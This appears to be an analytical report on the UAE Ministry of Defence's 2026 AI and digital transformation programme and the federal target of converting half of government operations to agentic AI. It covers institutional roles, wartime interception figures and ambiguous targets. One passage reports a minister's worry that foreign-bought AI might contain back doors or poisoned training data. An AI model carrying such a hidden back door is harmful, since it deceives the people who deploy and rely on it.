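# The UAE Ministry of Defence's 2026 artificial intelligence and digital transformation programme

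## The ministry, the armed forces and the situation in spring 2026

In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates across the Gulf from Iran, announced a set of digital transformation and artificial intelligence projects. Gulf News reported that the ministry wants the projects to modernise its operational systems and strengthen readiness. The office of an assistant minister of state will oversee them. Three days earlier the federal government had set a target of moving half of its operations to "agentic" AI within two years, a push that Gokulan describes in *UAE's next AI leap*. Both announcements came about eight weeks after Iran began firing missiles and drones at the country.

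The ministry's statement is brief, and a phrase like "the defence sector" can cover anything from a payroll system to an air defence network. The scope of the phrase depends partly on what the ministry controls.

### Who commands and who administers

The President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is Supreme Commander of the armed forces, according to the UAE Government's page *Armed forces*. The federation was formed in 1971, and on 6 May 1976 its rulers agreed to unify their forces.

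*The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, in UAE Legislation's English text, makes defence a matter for the federation alone and allows only the state to raise an army, navy or air force. The commander in chief and the chief of the general staff are appointed and dismissed by federal decree. The Cabinet answers for the forces to the President and to the Supreme Council, which is made up of the rulers of the emirates. A Supreme Defence Council, chaired by the President, advises on defence, including how the forces are equipped and developed. The Minister of Defence sits on it with the ministers of finance, interior and foreign affairs, but the constitution gives the defence minister no command of troops.

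Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Crown Prince of Dubai, has been Minister of Defence and a Deputy Prime Minister since 14 July 2024, when The National's *Sheikh Hamdan and Sheikh Abdullah appointed Deputy Prime Ministers* (2024) reported his appointment. His father, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai, previously held the defence post, and an older message on the ministry's website, Al Maktoum's *Prime Minister and Minister of Defence*, still bears both titles. The Minister of State for Defence Affairs, Mohamed bin Mubarak Fadhel Al Mazrouei, ranks below Sheikh Hamdan. He has a degree in business administration and ran the Abu Dhabi Crown Prince's Court as its undersecretary from 2009 to 2022, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Mohamed bin Mubarak Fadhel Al Mazrouei*. Lieutenant General Issa Saif bin Ablan Al Mazrouei, who shares his family name, heads the uniformed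 services as Chief of Staff of the armed forces.

These men meet in the Defence Council, which the minister chairs. It is separate from the President's Supreme Defence Council. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs first Defence Council meeting of 2026* (2026) lists the minister of state, the chief of staff and the ministry's undersecretary, Lieutenant General Ibrahim Nasser Al Alawi, among those present in February.

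The law separates the ministry from the armed forces less clearly than the organisation chart does. Article 4 of the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Law No. 1* (1972), as later amended, charges the Ministry of Defence with organising the federal armed forces and supervising "all issues related thereto". It also makes the ministry responsible for military service, mobilisation and, since 1994, the forces' buildings and roads. The UAE Ministry of Defence's *Our Vision* describes the ministry's mission more narrowly, as designing defence strategy and policy and setting priorities for national capabilities. It treats the General Headquarters as a separate body with which the ministry has to coordinate its decisions. The forces have their own statute, a 2020 decree-law that charges them with defending the country's territory, waters and airspace, protecting the constitutional order and helping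 to keep internal security. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) put their strength at about 63,000 active uniformed personnel.

The ministry writes policy and supervises, while the forces fight under a chain of command that ends with the President. But the ministry is closely tied to the military. Its undersecretary is a general, its wartime spokesman is a brigadier general, and the law gives it a claim to supervise nearly everything the forces do. A project that belongs to "the ministry" could therefore be either office software for its own staff or a system that officers at headquarters use in operations.

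### Three terms

Digital transformation means moving work from paper and scattered files onto shared software and data, and usually reorganising the work along the way. For example, a supply office could, without using any AI, move its contracts from filing cabinets into a database that alerts staff ninety days before each contract expires.

AI decision support is software that analyses data and gives a forecast, ranking or recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. In the same supply office, a model might compare one supplier's prices and late deliveries with those of its rivals and recommend a new tender. The official might remember that the rivals were worse and renew the contract anyway.

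Agentic AI carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. An agentic system instructed to keep an office supplied with printer toner would detect that the supply contract was about to expire, request quotations from several firms, compare them, draft a new contract and place the order. Its designers may or may not require an official to approve the order first. The system is agentic in both cases, so the term alone indicates little about human control.

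Official Arabic texts call agentic AI *al-dhaka al-istinai al-musaid*, literally "assisting AI". The English adjective comes from "agent", someone who acts, while the Arabic one describes a helper. An official who works from the Arabic could reasonably picture a tool that helps a person decide, which is close to decision support, whereas an English reader pictures software that places the order itself. This difference may affect which systems people count. A chatbot that drafts replies for a clerk fits "assisting AI" well but "agentic AI" poorly, so a department could report progress in Arabic that would look doubtful in English.

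### What defence officials had said about AI

Emirati officials had talked about AI in defence for about five years before the April announcement, mostly in general terms. Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, gave the most specific account of the difficulties at the International Defence Conference linked to the 2021 IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Warner reported in *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI* that Al Olama put local expertise first. He argued that if the people who deploy a system do not understand what it can do, rare and unforeseen events will end up harming people. He placed computing power next, along with enough varied training data to limit poor decisions and bias.

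He also worried that an AI system bought abroad might contain a back door or have been trained on poisoned data, and that the buyer would find out late. Cost was another concern. If a drone costs $1,000 and the system that stops it costs $200,000, the defender pays two hundred times as much as the attacker. To justify the effort, he argued that as machines produce more of a country's wealth, defending them becomes "as critical as defending the sovereignty of the nation", a claim that seems less like rhetoric five years later.

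In September 2021 the UAE signed two separate memoranda with Britain. One, on AI, covered the transfer of knowledge, investment and standards, and was part of a wider "Partnership for the Future" between the two governments. The other was a research and development agreement between the Tawazun Economic Council, an Emirati body for the defence industry, and the UK Ministry of Defence. *UAE, Britain ink defense research and AI tech deals* (Helou, 2021) cites an industry source who expected the defence memorandum to concentrate on research programmes, supply chains and maintenance, and did not list AI. Neither memorandum, as Helou described them, set up a military AI project.

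The ministry's main policy document is its National Defence Strategy, *الإستراتيجية الوطنية للدفاع لدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة* (2023). The section on AI in defence has two paragraphs. In one, the ministry promises cooperation at home to make the UAE a leading AI power, in line with the country's long-range plan for 2071. In the other, it promises cooperation abroad with governments, industry and universities. The section names no system, budget or deadline, and sets no rule for what AI may do in an operation. In *Minister of State for Defense*, an undated message on the ministry's website, Al Bowardi, a former minister of state for defence affairs, had similarly linked the ministry's interest in AI to the national ambition to lead in advanced technology and to improve government performance.

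At a Defence Council meeting in September 2025, Sheikh Hamdan spoke of using innovation and advanced technology to build an integrated defence system, according to the Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs third Defence Council meeting of 2025* (2025). In February 2026 the council reviewed modernisation, the adoption of new technologies and plans to improve readiness. That same month Al Olama lectured to officers and officials at the National Defence College (2026). He named energy, cybersecurity, logistics, healthcare and education as priority sectors of the national AI strategy, but not defence. He told them that the biggest challenges were big data, mis-targeting and deepfakes, and that the best remedy for all of them was more AI. The college's summary does not explain "mis-targeting", which could refer to weapons or to information that reaches the wrong people.

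### The war from 28 February

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated against the UAE and other Gulf states. Within four days the ministry had counted more than 1,000 incoming weapons, Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* for the defence publisher Janes. On 8 March the President visited the ministry for a briefing on the forces' readiness. *UAE President visits Ministry of Defence* (2026), on mohamedbinzayed.ae, lists his adviser on strategic research and advanced technology among those accompanying him.

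The ministry kept publishing running totals, which were reported by Janes (2026) and by newspapers such as the Abu Dhabi daily Aletihad, in *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026).

| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones | Deaths | Injuries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March (detected) | 186 | 8 | 812 | – | – | Binnie |
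| 10 March (detected) | 262 | 8 | 1,475 | 6 | 122 | Aletihad |
| 31 March (engaged) | 433 | 19 | 1,977 | – | – | Janes |
| 2 April (engaged) | 457 | 19 | 2,038 | 12 | 191 | Aletihad |
| 6 April (engaged) | 519 | 26 | 2,210 | – | 221 | Aletihad |

The figures for 10 March are the most useful because the ministry broke them down by outcome. Its air defences destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles, or about 92%, while 19 fell into the sea and 2 struck UAE territory. They intercepted 1,385 of 1,475 drones, or about 94%, and the other 90 came down inside the country. Drones still made up nearly all the weapons that landed in the UAE because there were so many more of them. From the end of March the totals count weapons "engaged", which does not separate hits from misses, so they cannot be used to calculate an interception rate. All of these numbers come from the ministry, which was a party to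 the fighting.

The ministry's totals also lend some support to Al Olama's complaint about cost. At his illustrative prices, 2,210 drones would cost an attacker about $2.2 million and the defender about $442 million. The real prices, which the totals do not include, were surely different, but the imbalance he described had become real.

By 2 April the ministry had counted twelve people killed: two members of the armed forces, a Moroccan civilian contracted to the forces, and nine Pakistani, Nepali, Bangladeshi, Palestinian and Indian nationals. Attacks continued after the ministry announced its AI projects. On 4 May air defences dealt with 12 ballistic missiles, 3 cruise missiles and 4 drones, and three people suffered moderate injuries, according to the Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm in *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). Further interceptions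 followed on 12 July, Pavithran reported for Gulf News in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*. In August two Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea, Pavithran reported in *UAE Defence Ministry*.

Iran struck critical infrastructure and American data processing facilities in the UAE, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates*. The article does not give the sites, dates or extent of the damage. The strikes bear on the ministry's plans because AI that runs in a data centre stops when the data centre does, unless someone has arranged for the work to move elsewhere.

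The same article also makes the more contentious claim that the UAE took part in the attack on Iran. DefenseScoop wrote that the Emirati military conducted joint strikes on Iran's weapons arsenal and supplied data and intelligence to the United States and Israel, but it did not attribute this to a named official. In its running totals, the ministry reports air defence and casualties, and implies, without saying so directly, that the Iranian attacks were unprovoked aggression. Emirati participation would also be legally awkward, since Article 140 of the constitution prohibits offensive war. The claim should be attributed to DefenseScoop until an official on either side confirms it.

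### Whether the war caused the programme

No source shows that the war prompted the programme. Gulf News reported the ministry's reasons as modernisation, readiness, efficiency and alignment with the UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031, a civilian plan for more agile digital government. *UAE Advances Defense Capabilities Through AI Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives much the same list. Neither article lists the war as a reason.

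The programme may have been in preparation before the attacks began. The ministry had put AI into its strategy in 2023, and the Defence Council discussed readiness and new technologies together in February, before the first missile. Eight weeks is also a short time to conceive a package of projects and line up partners, although it is long enough to announce one already in preparation. The attacks could still have influenced the announcement, since a ministry that has spent eight weeks counting incoming drones has obvious uses for faster data analysis, and "readiness" sounds like a wartime word. The federal target is another possible explanation for the date, because it covered the whole federal government and came three days before the ministry's statement.

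The war may well have changed which projects the ministry put first, or how soon it wanted them. Project plans or contracts from before 28 February would show whether it did.

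## What the ministry announced in April 2026

The ministry does not appear to have published any plans or contracts for the programme. The announcement is known only from a few short press reports, published from 26 April 2026 onward, which are so similar that they probably draw on one ministry statement. The original statement does not seem to be available in Arabic or English from the ministry or WAM, the state news agency. Gulf News printed the fullest version, in seven short paragraphs, so its wording is the best guide to what the ministry promised.

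### How the press versions differ

Other outlets shortened or reworded the same material. SceneNow's *AI & Digital Projects Planned to Modernise UAE Defence Systems* (2026) and The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE defence ministry taps AI to sharpen military planning and operations* cover most of its points, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds a paragraph on the federal government.

| Outlet | What AI will support | What the new systems are for | Federal 50% target |
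|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | Planning, data analysis | Resource management | Absent |
| The Global Filipino Magazine | Planning, data analysis | Resource management | Absent |
| SceneNow | Planning, data analysis, decision-making | Resource management, operational coordination | Absent |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Planning, data analysis | Not specified | In the last paragraph |

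SceneNow's two additions matter most. "Decision-making" brings the programme closer to the choices commanders make, and "operational coordination" sounds like units working together in the field. The Gulf News list could equally describe a civilian finance department. SceneNow's writer may have found both terms in a longer Arabic text, or may have added them to expand a short press release. Neither should be counted among the ministry's promises until the original text is found.

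Gulf News wrote of advanced systems for managing resources. MIT Sloan's editors shortened this to "advanced systems", which in an article about defence could suggest weapons. They also wrote that the ministry was "in the process of introducing" the projects, whereas Gulf News had described it as "preparing to roll out" a package.

CoinGeek's *UAE to use AI in defense* credits Gulf News but describes the role of the unnamed "strategic partners" differently. Gulf News reported that the oversight office will supervise the projects "in collaboration with" these partners, which may or may not mean that the partners will supervise them too. CoinGeek reported that they will. The difference could be important, because a partner that also supplied software would be supervising its own work.

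### What the ministry promised

According to Gulf News, the programme focuses on AI for planning and data analysis and on systems for resource management, with the aim of responding faster to threats. The projects are part of a "wider strategy" that includes digital infrastructure, AI across defence operations and national capability. The ministry did not name that strategy, which could be the National Defence Strategy of 2023 or an internal document. On a strict reading, the ministry could complete all the projects without having integrated AI across its operations.

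The ministry committed to very little on planning and data analysis. It did not specify whose planning it meant, and a defence ministry plans budgets, recruitment and purchases as well as campaigns. The AI is to "support" this work, so a person would still draw up the plans. The ministry could meet this commitment by buying a few hundred chatbot licences. The commitment would be more convincing if a named department used a named tool for a full planning cycle, such as the annual budget for spare parts, and then compared the tool's forecasts with what the forces consumed.

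The promise on resource management may not involve AI. Gulf News places these systems "alongside" the use of AI, so a conventional database of vehicles, stores and staff would satisfy it, and may be the better purchase for many supply problems. The ministry also promised only "development", which could end with a prototype. This is probably the easiest promise to check, because a supply organisation already keeps records. For example, if mechanics waited nine days for a part before the system arrived and four days a year later, and the stock of parts and the demand for them stayed about the same, the system probably helped.

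The ministry hopes to respond faster to "evolving security and technological challenges" at home and abroad, but it named no product for doing so. The phrase is broad enough to cover both a drone attack and a flaw in widely used software. To show an improvement, officials would first have to measure how long the ministry takes now, for instance between learning of a new type of drone and sending units new instructions. Interception totals from the war cannot serve as the measure because they also depend on radars, missiles, crews and what Iran fired.

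Digital infrastructure means the data centres, networks and computers on which everything else runs. After the Iranian strikes on data facilities, delivery ought to include the ability to keep working when a site goes down. A contract or a new building would show only that the ministry had spent money. Engineers can test that ability by switching off one data centre during an exercise and timing how long essential services take to resume elsewhere.

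The promise to integrate AI "across defence operations" is the broadest and the hardest to interpret. "Operations" can mean air patrols and missile defence, or the daily running of an organisation. Gulf News seems to use the word in the second sense earlier in the same report, where it says the ministry wants to align "operations" with a more agile digital government, a goal that does not obviously apply to air patrols. The Arabic word the ministry most likely used, *amaliyat*, is just as ambiguous, so even the original text might not settle the meaning. To show that it had kept this promise, the ministry would need to list the functions it meant and report how many now use AI.

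Some evidence suggests that the programme extends beyond the ministry's own offices. Gulf News reports that the ministry wants the projects to strengthen the armed forces' position among leading adopters of advanced technology. The Global Filipino Magazine describes the package as modernising how the armed forces plan and manage resources. Neither report identifies a military unit that will receive anything, but a programme confined to civilian staff would do little to improve the forces' standing.

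The last promise, "national capabilities", could refer to trained Emirati staff, Emirati companies or control over the technology itself. The Global Filipino Magazine takes it to mean capabilities that outlast the current projects and can lead later ones. The ministry's magazine, Al Jundi, has set a more demanding standard. In its pages, *Military Artificial Intelligence and Digital Sovereignty Towards Defence Without Dependence* treats AI as a foundation of national sovereignty and argues that military superiority increasingly depends on turning large amounts of data into faster and more accurate decisions. To meet the standard in that title, Emirati engineers would need more than training courses. They would have to be able to repair, change and retrain a system after its foreign supplier had left. The ministry could test this by asking them to do so while the supplier is still available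 to help.

### What the ministry left out

The ministry did not name the projects or say how many there are. It also gave no budget, start or finish date, supplier or measure of success.

The need for secrecy explains part of this. A country under missile attack has good reason not to tell Iran who writes its air defence software, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the total budget or the completion date of a resource management system. The federal directive of 23 April gives a percentage and a deadline, although the percentage may be hard to calculate. The ministry's programme has neither, so if officials declare it a success in 2028, outsiders will have no stated target to check that claim against.

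### The oversight office

The Assistant Minister of State for Digital Transformation, Technology and Artificial Intelligence heads the office in charge of the programme. There appears to be no public information on who holds the post, when the government created it, or whom the office reports to.

Judging by the title, the assistant minister of state would most naturally work under Mohamed Al Mazrouei, the ministry's Minister of State for Defence Affairs. The other possible superior is Omar Al Olama. The UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* gives his title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. Much of the office's remit overlaps with his, but nothing public connects the office to him.

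The foreign ministry has a similar arrangement, which makes the first reading somewhat more likely. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024), that ministry has an Office of the Assistant Foreign Minister for Advanced Science and Technology, which wrote the country's international AI policy jointly with Al Olama's office. The assistant minister belongs to the foreign ministry and works with the Minister of State for AI as a partner. The defence office may well follow the same pattern, with Al Mazrouei as its superior, but this is an inference.

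The government does publicise some appointments of assistant ministers, so general practice does not fully explain the silence about the office's head. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves appointment of Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs* (2026) gives the name, previous job and new responsibilities of Mohamed Rashid bin Taliah, whom the Prime Minister appointed in March 2026 to handle exchanges of government knowledge with other countries. The defence ministry may treat its own appointments as more sensitive, or the notice of this one may have attracted no attention.

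The reporting line matters because another part of the ministry already works on information technology. The magazine Al Jundi identifies Brigadier General Ali Yousef bin Roga Al Zaabi as head of the ministry's Executive Directorate of Communications and Information Technology. His speech at a conference covered the operational readiness of the armed forces, so his interests evidently extend beyond office IT. Al Jundi also placed an assistant chief of staff for joint capabilities at the same event "at the Ministry of Defence", another sign that the ministry and the military headquarters overlap closely.

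The assistant minister's office might, for example, supervise a project that connects a supply database to a network run by Al Zaabi's directorate, and no public document indicates who would prevail if the two disagreed. The Defence Council could settle such a dispute, but the participant lists for its first two meetings of 2026 do not name an assistant minister. For the second meeting, Government of Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs second Defence Council Meeting of 2026* (2026) names only the minister, the chief of staff and the undersecretary, and mentions senior officers without naming them.

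### The UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031

The ministry tied its projects to the UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031, a civilian policy that The Global Filipino Magazine describes as a national agenda for a leaner and more responsive government. The ministry did not cite any duty that the strategy places on federal bodies or any target that the defence projects would help meet, so the link to the strategy does not show what the programme must achieve.

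The digital strategy is separate from the UAE Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031, which the government launched in 2017. The ministry cited the digital strategy rather than the AI strategy, even though its announcement gave AI equal prominence. One reason may be that Al Olama left out defence when he listed the AI strategy's priority sectors at the National Defence College in February. The digital strategy also suits the ministry's projects, which concern databases and networks as much as AI.

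Digital government in the UAE has mostly meant services to the public. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, on the 23 April session, traces their development from mobile phone services to UAE Pass, an identity verification system, and then to Government Services 2.0, a programme for offering services before people ask for them. For example, a government that has recorded a birth could begin the family's other paperwork without waiting for an application. A defence ministry has fewer such customers. The same methods could work well for its conscripts, suppliers and pensioners, but they offer little guidance on analysing intelligence or moving ammunition.

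The government's reports share this civilian emphasis. The Arabic contents list of its *Government Digital Transformation Report 2023* covers eleven sectors, from health and education to infrastructure and the environment. Security shares a chapter with justice and the courts, and there is no chapter on defence. In the 2024 edition, the President describes technology as a bridge to progress, security and stability, a description that could cover defence but does not mention it.

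Two newer arrangements could bring more scrutiny. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* describes one of them, a body chaired by Al Olama that takes over the telecommunications regulator's digital government work and the functions of the AI office and the national data office. The authority is meant to align digital projects across federal and local government. If its mandate extends to defence, the ministry's projects would have a second supervisor outside the ministry.

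The other is an AI Readiness Index for federal entities, which Al Olama announced at the government's annual meetings. The index could supply the measure that the ministry omitted if it includes the ministry and the government publishes the scores. Al Jundi's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index for Federal Entities launched* quotes Al Olama's figure of 97% for the use of AI tools across government entities, so an index that counted only that use could show almost no improvement from a new programme.

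### The link to the agentic AI target

Gulf News reported that the ministry launched the initiative "under the directives of the country's leadership". The newspaper's report does not mention agentic AI or the federal target of 50%. Emirati officials routinely credit the leadership's directives, so the phrase may not refer to the federal directive that the government had issued three days earlier.

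Other outlets reported the two announcements together. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East added the government target at the end of its article, introduced only by the word "Earlier", and followed it with the Prime Minister's statement that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time". CoinGeek combined the defence projects and the target in one headline. According to Gulf News, the ministry promised AI that supports planning and data analysis, but someone who read only the combined reports could easily conclude that it had promised software that makes and carries out its own decisions.

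The Minister of Defence, Sheikh Hamdan, has a personal connection to the federal project. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that he attended a review of it on 12 May. But he is also a Deputy Prime Minister and chairs Dubai's Executive Council, and either post would explain his presence. Either could also explain his role in The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), from late November, which concerns the use of agentic AI in government services and processes.

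### Projects since April

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to have identified a project that the ministry had started or completed under the programme. In June, the Defence Council reviewed "future projects" supporting the ministry's priorities, but its published summary does not name them or mention AI. If the council discussed the April package, the ministry still regarded at least part of it as future work.

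Nothing links the programme to two later developments that look relevant. Stassis's *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force* (2026) reported that in July the UAE and US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced a joint body called Task Force Talon Synapse to speed up the development of military AI applications. The task force is an arrangement with a foreign military, whereas the ministry presented the April package as a national programme under its own oversight office. On 28 November, Emirates 24|7's *defenseAI officially launches operations in UAE* (2026) reported the launch of a UAE company that specialises in AI software for defence. The company could supply the programme, but its launch is not evidence that the ministry has bought anything.

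## The federal agentic AI target and how far it reaches the ministry

If the federal target covers the Ministry of Defence, Sheikh Hamdan has until about April 2028 to move half of his ministry's work to agentic AI, and the government will assess him on how he handles the change. The official texts suggest that the target does cover the ministry, but they are inconclusive, partly because they differ on what the half refers to.

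### From the President to a team in each ministry

The Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the target at the Cabinet meeting of 23 April and credited it to directives from the President. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister who chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the project, and below him Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs a taskforce that leads the work.

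By June, Emarat Al Youm was describing Al Gergawi as chairman of the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, which is probably the taskforce under a new name. Sheikh Mansour works through the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The Dubai daily Al Bayan (2026) reported that he chaired the council's 1 July meeting, where members reviewed the project's phases, workstreams and targets. The council discussed the project again in September and October.

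On 18 May the Cabinet adopted a framework that gives every ministry and federal entity a role, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each body forms a team under its minister or head, drawn from the officials who run its services, operations, digital transformation and AI. The team puts the new way of working into practice, sets targets and chooses indicators to measure progress.

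In the Ministry of Defence, this would mean a team under Sheikh Hamdan. The assistant minister whose office supervises the April projects would be an obvious member, but no public report mentions such a team.

This chain and the military one both start with the President but separate directly below him. The AI target therefore reaches the Ministry of Defence as a government department. It would reach an air defence unit only if someone in the military chain passed it on.

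### How the government will assess ministers

According to the April announcement, the government will assess "ministers, directors general, and entities" for two years on their ability to adopt the change, speed in applying the new standards, understanding of the technology, and skill in using AI tools to create new ways of working. The government has not published a scale, weights or the consequences of a poor score.

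Speed is the only item on that list that anyone can check from dates alone. Skill is the closest to a measure of quality, but it covers only how well a minister understands AI. A minister could understand it very well while the ministry's agents wrongly rejected one valid application in twenty. The announcement's rollout conditions are more demanding. The project will proceed in phases, with wider rollout depending on "continuous performance and impact assessment", and its aims include lower costs and better services. Wrong rejections could count against a ministry at that stage if its indicators include them.

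However, each ministry's team chooses those indicators, and the minister heads the team, so ministers help choose the measures used to review their own performance. This is partly justified because a tax authority and a foreign ministry do different work, and the people inside each know best what good work looks like. The arrangement still needs an outside check, which Al Gergawi's committee could provide by requiring a few common measures, such as error rates and staff hours saved. It has not published any.

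The emphasis on speed also suits some ministries better than others. Rushing to automate the supply of spare parts for air defence radars is much riskier than rushing to automate meeting-room bookings, where the likely harm is some double bookings. A sensible defence minister might therefore accept a low score for speed.

### One process from selection to review

The government has published the stages of the project in pieces over eight months, so a hypothetical example may help show how they fit together. A ministry registers new suppliers by hand. A company emails its trade licence, tax certificate and bank details. A clerk checks them, then either adds the company to the list or writes back to ask for a missing document.

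The team first has to choose the process. Al Bayan reported on 9 September that in the project's first phase, officials counted and assessed the government's services, operations and tasks and ranked them by priority. Supplier registration would probably rank high, because the rules are clear, the papers are standard and a clerk can reverse a mistake. In August, more than 100 federal officials discussed how to classify tasks at a workshop, as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The workshop launched a "strategic" workstream, covering policy, foresight and government performance, under the motto "human leads, AI enables". The officials also looked for ways to avoid duplication, so two ministries that both register suppliers might end up sharing one agent.

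The team then redesigns the procedure. At its April meeting, the Cabinet approved a Code for Government Services and Zero Bureaucracy, which gives federal bodies a single model for simplifying procedures. It also approved a guide to digital projects that recommends feasibility studies and pilots. During the redesign, the team might find that nobody needs the tax certificate, because the tax authority already holds the same information. If the team skipped this step, its agent would still perform the unnecessary check.

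The agent then needs data, and the Cabinet approved two policies for this in April as well. One makes designated digital records the official source of core data. The other lets government bodies collect information once and share it securely, including with local governments and the private sector. Under these policies, the agent could look up the company's licence in the register of the emirate that issued it, so the company would not have to send a copy.

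The agent would also repeat the register's mistakes. If the emirate renewed a company's licence on a Sunday but the federal copy was not updated until Thursday, the agent would rely on the outdated record and reject a valid company for four days. A clerk holding the renewed licence might have noticed the mismatch.

The team would build and run the agent using FedAI, a shared technical platform for the federal government. The Cabinet approved it on 25 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Two days later, Al Bayan reported that a federal body can use the platform's single gateway to see which suppliers the government has approved, what they offer, how others have used it and what it takes to connect it to existing systems. This should spare each ministry from assembling its own models, servers and contracts.

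FedAI also offers sovereign hosting for open models, which a government can download and run on computers it controls. The ministry could then process a supplier's bank details without sending them to a foreign company. Officials present the platform as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools. This may be its most immediate benefit, since staff in any ministry may put sensitive data into a public chatbot when they are short of time. The government also promises access to leading global models in a "sovereign environment", but it has not explained how that would work for closed models, whose files the foreign owner normally keeps.

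Before launch, the agent would go through a services laboratory that the government opened in October. Al Bayan reported that the laboratory helps ministries choose priority services, tests the new versions with users and checks that a service is ready before it launches or expands. In the example, a few dozen companies would try to register, and the team would fix whatever confused them.

Supplier registration qualifies for this test because outsiders use it. Approving an employee's leave or moving stock between two warehouses has no outside customer, and the published description of the laboratory does not cover such work. Most of a defence ministry's processes are internal in this way. They would need an equivalent test elsewhere, and the government has not described one.

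After launch, the team would review the results against its indicators, such as the days from application to approval, the hours clerks spent and the number of valid companies turned away. If the results were good, the ministry could extend the agent to renewals. This periodic review is separate from daily monitoring of the agent, which is a matter of human control.

The first four agents did not take this route. The government launched them on 20 May, two days after the Cabinet approved the framework and months before the council reviewed the inventory of services and tasks, so they must have been in development already. Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes the launch, which took place at a retreat for more than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials. The agents work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support.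 Their official descriptions are modest. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent gives human staff faster access to information. Only the technical support agent "manages" anything, namely IT services. By these descriptions, at least two of the four could be classed as decision support.

### Training the staff

The Cabinet decided in May to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, in five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and future trainers. A digital platform that runs on agentic AI will adapt lessons to each employee's job and level.

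Early sessions were much smaller. More than 300 officials from over 50 ministries and federal bodies attended a June workshop on government operations and services, according to Aletihad. Later that month, 600 employees of the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs attended another workshop.

On 27 November the government named nine companies that will help with the training. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. All but ai71 and Accenture were also among the 17 companies that joined FedAI as partners that week, so seven companies will teach officials to use a kind of product they also supply to the government. It makes sense to include them because they know the technology well, but an official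 who has learned about agents from a vendor may find it harder to conclude that a simple database or a shorter form would do the job.

### What the 50% is a percentage of

The wording of the target varies between official statements and sometimes within a single one.

| Date (2026) | What the government will convert | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | "Sectors and services"; also "sectors, services, and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
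| 12 May | "Sectors and services"; also "processes and services" | Dubai Protocol |
| 18 May | "At least" 50% of "services and operations" | Dubai Media Office |
| 19 June | Operations, procedures and services | Emarat Al Youm |
| 10 August | Operations, services and tasks | ANI |
| 27 November | Sectors, services and operations | Al Bayan |
| 27 November | Operations, procedures and services | Ata |

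Some of this is surely loose drafting, but the choice of unit greatly affects the result. Health is a sector, and a hospital licence is a service. Issuing the licence involves several processes, each with many tasks, such as checking a signature. If the government counted sectors, a single agent that handled hospital licences might be enough to mark health as converted, but if it counted tasks, the same agent would add very little to the total.

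What counts as conversion has also changed. In April the Prime Minister spoke of agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". In June Al Gergawi described models "supported by" agentic AI, and Ata's report in November uses the same phrase. Under the later wording, a service could count as converted even if the agent only helps a clerk who decides every case. That is easier to achieve and, for many services, probably wiser.

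Counting processes can greatly overstate how much work a ministry has automated, as another invented example shows. A ministry has 40 processes, which together take its staff 100,000 hours a year. It automates 20 of them and reports that it has reached 50%. But it chose small ones, such as parking permits and room bookings, which together take only 8,000 hours a year, so it has automated 8% of its work measured by staff hours.

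The ministry has saved less than that. If clerks still spend a quarter of the old time checking the agents' work, the saving is 6,000 hours, or 6% of the total. The other 20 processes take 92,000 hours, an average of 4,600 each. If the ministry had automated 11 of these instead, it would have converted slightly over half of its working hours but only 27.5% of its processes.

The ministry could also raise its score without automating anything more. If it divided one of its automated processes into five on paper, it would have 24 automated processes out of 44, or about 55%.

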